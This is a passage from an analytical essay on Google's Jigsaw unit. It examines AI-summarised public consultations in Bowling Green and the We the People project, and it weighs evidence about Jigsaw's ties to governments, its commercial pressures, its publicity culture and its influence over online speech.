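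Jigsaw's software then used Gemini, Google's language model, to find topics and subtopics in the ideas and sort each idea into them. Gemini summarised each subtopic using only the ideas in it, and wrote an overview from those summaries. The software used the votes, not Gemini's reading of the text, to find where people agreed and disagreed. The design studio Polygraph turned the results into a public website with 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

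Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* reports 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes, and Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas. Later accounts confuse these numbers. Albergotti wrote of a 4,000-person town hall, and Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, wrote that residents submitted 2,000 ideas, from which the AI identified 3,940 concepts.

The organisers clearly solved Gorman's turnout problem. But the common claim that one in ten residents took part is based on the city's population, although the conversation was county-wide. For the county, the figure is closer to one in twenty. The average participant cast about 131 votes, and the average idea received about 263, from only around 3% of participants. Near-unanimous support for an idea may therefore mean agreement among a few hundred people who chose to take part.

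Lukensmeyer also wrote that the participants' demographics closely matched the community's. According to Polygraph's report, the organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check the claim against the votes.

Jigsaw's evidence of impact comes mostly from surveys. Jigsaw says that 90% of the local leaders surveyed understood the community's wishes better, and that they estimated the AI report had saved them an average of 28 days' work. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* adds that 83% of residents surveyed thought the report would lead to a better plan. These opinions and expectations don't show that the county decided anything differently.

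The best evidence so far about decisions is the BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the volunteers presented to the county's governing body that April. They considered the public's ideas alongside their own and recommended nine priority initiatives. The plan includes some ideas that were popular with the public. For example, participants almost unanimously wanted more medical specialists, so that patients would not have to travel to Nashville, and wanted to preserve historic buildings.

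However, the plan doesn't cite votes in support of its proposals, and people in a fast-growing county might have wanted more specialists anyway. A better test would be to compare the volunteers' priorities before and after they read the public's ideas, and to ask why they left some popular ones out. The volunteers do recommend consulting the public with similar technology for future five-year plans, which suggests they found it useful.

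Jigsaw's own research gives a reason to be careful about calling this deliberation. In *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) worked with 22 professional facilitators and distinguished gathering ideas from deliberating, in which people learn about a question, discuss it and reach a judgment together. They classed large online conversations with submissions and votes as gathering ideas, and warned that these are weaker "without a commitment to influence decisions".

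Lukensmeyer describes a much smaller process in Fort Collins, Colorado, that did have a clear route to a decision. Twenty residents selected by lottery spent thirty hours discussing the future of a disputed site. The city council put their recommendation on the ballot, and voters approved it.

### A focus group of 2,409 people

Jigsaw took a similar approach nationally with We the People, which it describes in *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*. It worked with the Napolitan Institute, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen founded in 2024. Rasmussen's Townhall column *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) gives the sample as 2,409 people, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. A recruitment firm matched the sample to the country by sex, age, race and political affiliation, and the project paid all participants. This sample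 supports claims about the public better than Bowling Green's open invitation, although people willing to complete three rounds of questions may still differ from those who are not.

In the first round, in September 2025, participants wrote about what freedom and equality meant to them, and AI asked follow-up questions, for example about the experiences behind their views. They then read and responded to what others had said, and voted on statements that AI had drawn from the conversation. According to *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026), people reviewed the topics that AI identified. The Napolitan Institute (2025) reported 1.6 million words and 2,700 hours of participation. That is about 660 words and 67 minutes per person, far more than in an ordinary poll.

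The project's final declaration, in April 2026, contained 27 statements. Each needed approval from two-thirds of the districts. This rule was less demanding than it sounds, because each district had five people, so three could form a majority. If 60% of Americans in every district supported a statement, a majority of five random people would support it about 68% of the time, which is just enough to pass. The rule probably made little difference, since most of the statements had over 80% support among participants.

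Rasmussen concluded that the country is not evenly polarised, that only fringe minorities reject its founding ideals, and that 80% of Americans hate the political fighting. According to Power 107's *AI polling*, a woman in the audience asked how people would line up on gun control, immigration and January 6. Rasmussen replied that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found, which didn't answer her question. One of the statements was that the law should apply to everyone in the same way, but people who agree with that can still disagree bitterly about whether it does.

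The method also selects for agreement. Jigsaw has published code for a "simulated jury", in which a language model predicts how participants would respond to statements and picks out those likely to win broad support. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but the selected statements are a poor measure of how much of it exists.

Yasmin Green told Albergotti that the share of participants who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40% to 68%. This is encouraging, but without a comparison group it's hard to say how much the AI contributed. An hour of reading and answering other people's views might have had a similar effect without the AI.

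### Whose views the summary keeps

Over 90% of participants in We the People told Jigsaw that the summary represented their opinions. The summary could still have left out most unusual views, because the people who hold those views could be among the rest.

Independent research suggests that Jigsaw's AI summaries could leave out minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and asked another 4,500 people to compare AI summaries with their own views. Across 18 language models, the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The study did not test Jigsaw's full system, which may do better because it summarises each subtopic separately. A minority view within a subtopic could still be missing from that subtopic's summary or from the overview that Gemini writes afterwards.

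The timing of a summary also affects what its mistakes can do. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that summaries should treat all ideas and participants fairly, because people base further discussion on those summaries. In Bowling Green, Gemini summarised the ideas after voting had ended, so a mistake could mislead officials but could not change the votes. In We the People, participants voted on statements that AI had written, so they could not vote for an idea the AI had missed.

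Jigsaw has less control over the categories in its sensemaking tools than it had in Perspective. For Perspective, Jigsaw defined toxicity for every site, and publishers could choose a threshold but could not see exactly how the model reached a score. In the sensemaking tools, either Gemini finds the topics in what participants write or the organisers supply their own list, so participants don't choose the categories. Organisers can also hide topics from the final report.

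Jigsaw still builds some judgments about good speech into its tools. Its newer code scores quotations for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and personal stories, and by default the report shows the highest-scoring ones first. This is milder than holding a comment for moderation, but an angry resident's fair complaint could still appear lower on the page.

Outsiders can check the work more easily because the sensemaking code is public, developers can replace Gemini with another model, and Bowling Green's organisers released the ideas and votes. However, Jigsaw does not actively maintain the code, so a county that wants to use it for its next five-year plan may have to maintain it.

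## Conflicts of interest: what documents and testimony show

Google funds Jigsaw and owns much of the technology Jigsaw uses. This is a conflict of interest because Google's other interests could bias Jigsaw's judgement, whether or not they do. Critics have pointed to Google's ties to the US government, its advertising business, its wish for good publicity and its influence over online speech. Their evidence ranges from Cohen's emails to complaints by anonymous staff.

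### Ties to governments

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, is the best-known critic of Google's government ties. In *Google Is Not What It Seems* (2014), he argued that Google's political ambitions were closely linked to US foreign policy, and that Google Ideas showed this. He thought Google's leaders sincerely believed they were doing good, and that this was part of the problem.

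Much of Assange's case is public record. In 2008 the State Department, Cohen's former employer, funded the first summit of a network of online activists that Cohen helped to launch. Google Ideas later ran events with the Council on Foreign Relations, and senior officers from US Cyber Command attended its 2013 conference. So Cohen knew many officials and shared some of their aims, but none of this establishes who set Google Ideas' priorities. Assange also cites diplomatic cables about Cohen's attempt to persuade Afghan phone companies to move their antennas onto US military bases. Cohen did this in 2009, while he was still a US official, so the cables are evidence about his government work rather than about Google.

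Assange also attached great importance to a visit he received in June 2011, while under house arrest in England. Schmidt and Cohen came with Lisa Shields, a vice president of the Council on Foreign Relations and Schmidt's partner at the time, and Scott Malcomson, an editor who joined the State Department three months later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's Eric Schmidt talks WikiLeaks with founder Julian Assange* describes the visit as research for *The New Digital Age*, and the transcript supports that. In one chapter of Assange's *When Google Met WikiLeaks*, Malcomson asks how technology will change societies over ten years, and Schmidt asks how readers will cope with misleading material from anonymous publishers.

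Two months later, WikiLeaks staff telephoned the State Department to warn it about a coming release of cables. Shields then emailed WikiLeaks to check that the call was genuine, and Assange concluded that officials were using her as a back channel. This account relies on Assange's word. If it is accurate, someone at the department knew of her contact with WikiLeaks and used it, but that doesn't mean the department had arranged the original visit.

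The claim that Cohen was working for "regime change" is much weaker. It comes from Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Texas, whose emails the hacking group Anonymous took in 2011. Fred Burton, a Stratfor vice president who had worked in State Department security, wrote that Google had "support and air cover" from the White House and the State Department, and a "covert role" in stirring up uprisings. He named Schmidt and Marty Lev, Google's director of security, as his sources.

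These are second-hand claims, and Burton was not consistent. The journalist Antony Loewenstein reproduces part of a report on the emails by the Lebanese newspaper Al-Akhbar. In that excerpt, Burton writes that Google was unsure whether Cohen had official backing or was "a hippie activist". Burton used the phrase "regime change" when saying that his source was still trying to find out whether Google's owners supported Cohen's efforts. Stratfor also took some of its information about Cohen from magazine and news articles.

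The emails are better evidence of Cohen's travel plans and of unease inside Google. Nanayakkara's *Wikileaks Global Intelligence Files, Israel Day 18* quotes a message in which Cohen planned to drive to the border between Azerbaijan and Iran to meet Iranian communities for a Google Ideas project on repressive societies. Another email draws on a note, allegedly from a senior Google executive, warning that one of his trips "further perpetuates the image of Jared as a spy". According to Assange, Google's leadership stopped planned meetings in Palestine and Turkey because they were too risky. A company running a covert operation would not normally treat it this way, but the response suggests that Google's executives understood how the work looked.

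Stronger evidence of political intervention appeared in 2016, when WikiLeaks drew attention to an email in an archive of Hillary Clinton's correspondence. The Washington Examiner quotes it at length. In the email, sent in July 2012 during the Syrian civil war, Cohen told three senior officials that his team was about to launch a tool for mapping defections from Bashar al-Assad's government. He thought this was important "in encouraging more to defect and giving confidence to the opposition". Al Jazeera would take over the tool, verify the data and broadcast it back into Syria. Cohen asked the officials to keep the plan secret and to tell him if he had overlooked anything. One of them, Jake Sullivan, forwarded the email to Clinton, describing the plan as "a pretty cool idea".

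Cohen himself described a Google project meant to help one side in a foreign war, and he consulted US officials before the public knew about it. The quoted messages don't show that the officials had asked for the tool, paid for it or changed it. Al Arabiya's *Google planned to help Syrian regime defectors leaked Clinton emails show* (2016) adds that the tool was open source and that Al Jazeera English used it in an article on its website. The project is hard to reconcile with Cohen's statement that Google "does not have a foreign policy". A defender could reasonably say that collecting and publishing verified defections is journalism, though journalists don't usually ask a government to check their plans.

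Schmidt replied publicly to Assange in 2014, telling ABC News that Assange was "very paranoid about things", according to The Conversation's *Julian Assange on Google surveillance and predatory capitalism*. He also said that Google had never collaborated with the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic surveillance, and had encrypted its data to keep governments out. His reply addressed Assange's claims about spying, but not his claims about Google Ideas.

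Jigsaw's government ties extended beyond the United States. In January 2018 its chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, told staff by email that Crown Prince Hussein of Jordan was joining as a research analyst working on cyberwar. Vice obtained the email and is the only source for the appointment. Gissou Nia, a human rights lawyer, objected that the heir to a throne cannot easily set aside his country's interests. Jigsaw declined to comment. Jigsaw makes tools for activists and journalists who fear governments, so they had good reason to ask what the prince could see. Vice did not report that he had seen anything sensitive or influenced a project.

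### Google's business

Google sells the search adverts that the Redirect Method uses, and it owns YouTube, where the counter-extremist and prebunking videos run. The sums are tiny, which weakens the simplest commercial argument, that Jigsaw drums up business for Google. At five cents a view, the 967,000 longer views in the prebunking test would have cost about $48,000. According to The Conversation, Google was already taking in $55 billion a year by the mid-2010s, a rate of $48,000 in less than half a minute.

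A more serious version of the conflict-of-interest criticism concerns which problems Jigsaw chooses. Its work has mostly treated harm as the work of outsiders, such as terrorists who recruit, trolls who harass and propagandists who deceive. Someone with no stake in Google might first ask whether YouTube's recommendations help extremist videos spread, or whether paying creators by audience size rewards manipulation. If so, the remedy would be to change YouTube. That could cost Google far more than a prebunking campaign, which uses a few adverts to teach viewers to be careful and leaves the product unchanged.

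The claim about motive is an inference from public facts about Google's business. None of the employees Vice quotes described being told to avoid criticising a Google product. Using Google's adverts also has an innocent explanation, since a charity trying to reach people who search for ISIS has to advertise where they search.

Perspective is weak evidence that Jigsaw was willing to put its mission ahead of advertising. In an experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced the number of adverts people saw, but Perspective's best-known users were other companies' sites, such as the New York Times, so most of any loss would have fallen on them.

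Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, make a related argument about publishers' dependence on Google. They studied Perspective through its public code and documents and through interviews, including one with Lucas Dixon, who founded the team that built it. News publishers already had a difficult relationship with Google. Perspective could reduce their moderation work, but using it meant relying on Google for one more service and possibly losing some editorial control. Perspective's closure bears out the worry about dependence. The New York Times also shared 16 million moderated comments, which Jigsaw used to develop further scores.

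Rieder and Skop also describe how the way a technical team defines a problem can determine its solution. Jigsaw acknowledged that the best discussions it had seen relied on people to guide them, but said this was labour-intensive and hard to scale. Once scale is a requirement, machine learning looks like the obvious solution. Engineers at a non-profit might well have reasoned the same way, so Jigsaw's preference for software could be explained without any commercial motive and is weak evidence of what Google wanted.

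In Perspective's defence, Rieder and Skop point out that a website using it has much more freedom than a user of a large social network, where moderation is hidden and the same for everyone. Green openly admitted a fairly benign commercial motive when she said that Jigsaw serves Google's long-term interest. The test of Jigsaw's independence is whether it would publish a finding that Google had caused a problem.

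### Publicity

Vice's technology site, Motherboard, spoke to more than a dozen current and former Jigsaw employees for its 2019 investigation. A former employee said that the real goal was "how many news stories can we get about this" and that Cohen set strategy according to what he thought the press would like. Framed press clippings about Jigsaw hung outside his office.

The most specific story concerns Security Planner, a website that teaches activists and dissidents how to stay safe online. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 with Citizen Lab, a digital rights research group. According to two insiders, Cohen insisted on a prominent Jigsaw logo on the home page and threatened to shut the project down without one. Another former employee said the dispute ended up "burning the relationship". Vice did not quote anyone from Citizen Lab, so the account comes only from Jigsaw's side, although it reflects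 badly on Jigsaw.

Vice kept its sources anonymous because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and feared retaliation. So many similar accounts are hard to dismiss, but people who talk to a reporter about a bad workplace are not a random sample of its staff. Dixon's farewell email of April 2019 is firmer evidence, because he signed it and had been Jigsaw's first engineer and chief scientist. He warned his colleagues, without saying which history he meant, that it was too easy to slide into a culture where "we rewrite our history to our benefit".

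Staff also described mistreatment of women and retaliation against people who complained. Such treatment would matter to Jigsaw's theory of change as well as to the people involved, because staff who are afraid to criticise their leaders are less likely to tell them that a tool does not work. About two dozen people had left the unit within roughly a year, and around 60 remained.

Jigsaw's spokesperson denied any problem with retaliation and said the culture had improved over the previous two years, but declined to answer specific questions. Cohen replied in more detail in an email to staff, which Vice published. "As CEO, I'm accountable for past failings", he wrote. He said that Jigsaw had interviewed everyone on the team in late 2017 and then carried out nearly all of the resulting recommendations, and that its scores in Google's staff survey had since improved.

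One former employee disagreed and described the period after the review as "business as usual". Six employees had run the review themselves. Ellen Pao, a former head of Reddit who works on diversity in technology companies, thought this would make its findings easy for managers to dismiss. Cohen's email dealt with how Jigsaw treated its staff, not with whether it chose projects for publicity.

Vice also concluded that Jigsaw had done little to improve the internet. That judgement may now be out of date for at least one tool, Outline. A source told Vice in 2019 that 50,000 people used it, whereas Jigsaw now counts more than thirty million users of apps that include it. The figures probably measure different things, but the difference is large. Vice had its own connection to Jigsaw, which had sponsored a VICE News series in 2016.

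The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) also found that appearance came ahead of substance in *The Current*, a digital magazine about online threats that Jigsaw launched in early 2020. CJR's *The misshapen pieces of Google's disinformation magazine* (2020) gave the first issue "a C+ at best". The issue explained disinformation in snippets, and its box for readers' comments offered only three ready-made responses, such as "Agree". It also included a map of disinformation campaigns, with a small-print note that Alphabet did not endorse the research behind it. The reviewer, Mathew Ingram, suspected that the timing of the launch was linked to pressure on Google from legislators in the US and Europe to act against misinformation.

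Readers could check Ingram's criticisms of the magazine, but his point about timing was a guess, and he took his account of Jigsaw's workplace from Vice. He describes the issue as covering what trolls and foreign campaigns do and what Google had built to stop them, which fits the argument about outside threats.

Seeking some publicity is useful in this work, because people can't use a security guide they haven't heard of. The danger, as with the troll campaign that Jigsaw bought, is that press coverage replaces evidence as the measure of success.

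### Power over speech

Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who had questioned Jigsaw's evidence, also told Vice that Perspective was "inherently problematic". She objected that Jigsaw kept developing it without wider input from civil society, but she praised uProxy, an older Jigsaw tool for getting round censorship. Her criticism was an expert's opinion, and Vice did not report her reasons in any detail.

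Rieder and Skop explain more fully what might be wrong. Perspective grew out of a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, a campaign of online abuse connected with video games. Jigsaw also relied on a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw had therefore listened to people whom abuse silences, but people whose comments the software might wrongly flag also had an interest in how Jigsaw defined toxicity. They are harder to invite to a meeting because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

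When many sites use the same scores, one company's idea of acceptable tone can spread to communities that would have chosen different rules. It also becomes hard to tell who is responsible for holding back a harmless comment, because a newspaper can blame the score and Jigsaw can reply that the newspaper chose the threshold. The commenter has little legal recourse, because US websites are generally not liable for what their users post and do not lose that protection by moderating badly.

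Many US conservatives make the stronger charge that technology companies use labels such as "hate speech" and "disinformation" to censor conservative opinions. Showing that Jigsaw does this would require evidence that its tools flag conservative comments more often than equally rude liberal ones, or that officials told it what to target. Perspective's best-documented errors affect minorities instead, and prebunking does not remove any content. Cohen's email about Syria shows contact with officials about a foreign war, but not that they directed Jigsaw's work on comments or disinformation.

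Even if a tool clearly flagged one side more often, people could dispute what that showed. CJR mentions a Washington Post report that Facebook found dozens of pages spreading false news after the 2016 election, nearly all of them right-leaning. Joel Kaplan, who ran Facebook's Washington office, argued against removing them all because this would "disproportionately affect conservatives". A neutral rule can affect one side more if that side breaks it more often, but people at the company still have to decide what counts as false, and their critics have no say in that decision.

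Jigsaw responds to the charge of censorship by arguing that abuse also silences people. This argument works well for threats but is less convincing for comments that are merely rude, because the commenter who loses the chance to speak may not have silenced anyone.

### Dependence and outside checks

Google can also shape Jigsaw's work without interfering in any project. Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and former employees told Forbes that Jigsaw lost between a third and half of its 50 staff. Alphabet did not confirm those numbers or explain the cuts to Jigsaw. Employees who know their parent company can cut their team may avoid embarrassing the company without being asked.

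The cuts also slightly weaken the harsher critics' case against Jigsaw. If Google had depended on Jigsaw for its reputation or for secret diplomacy, it would probably have protected the unit better, although its priorities may have changed after Cohen left in 2022.

A conflict of interest makes bias more likely, but it doesn't show whether a particular tool works. Google would benefit from favourable findings about prebunking whether or not the videos taught people anything, so researchers with different interests need to run the test. When Wang and colleagues did so, their results were close to those of Jigsaw's collaborators in the most artificial setting and diverged only in more realistic ones, which suggests a limit of the original experiment rather than a dishonest result. Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw also co-wrote the Twitter trials that found no meaningful change in behaviour, so Jigsaw's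 involvement has not kept disappointing results from being published.

Jigsaw works with outside academics and publishes data and code, and both practices are real safeguards. But Jigsaw's *Research* describes Perspective as joint work with Google's own Counter Abuse Technology team, so Jigsaw was only partly separate from the rest of Google. Rieder and Skop could study the code but had no access to the important decisions. Open code helps people understand how a tool works, but it doesn't explain why Jigsaw chose to build it or when Google will withdraw it.

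The gaps are mostly in how Google governs Jigsaw. Jigsaw does not appear to have an independent board, a standing arrangement for outsiders to evaluate every major tool and publish whatever they find, or a public register of its dealings with governments. With a register, people would have known about the Syrian project in 2012 and the crown prince's job in 2018. Instead, the public learned of Cohen's message to US officials four years later and of the prince's job from a leaked email.
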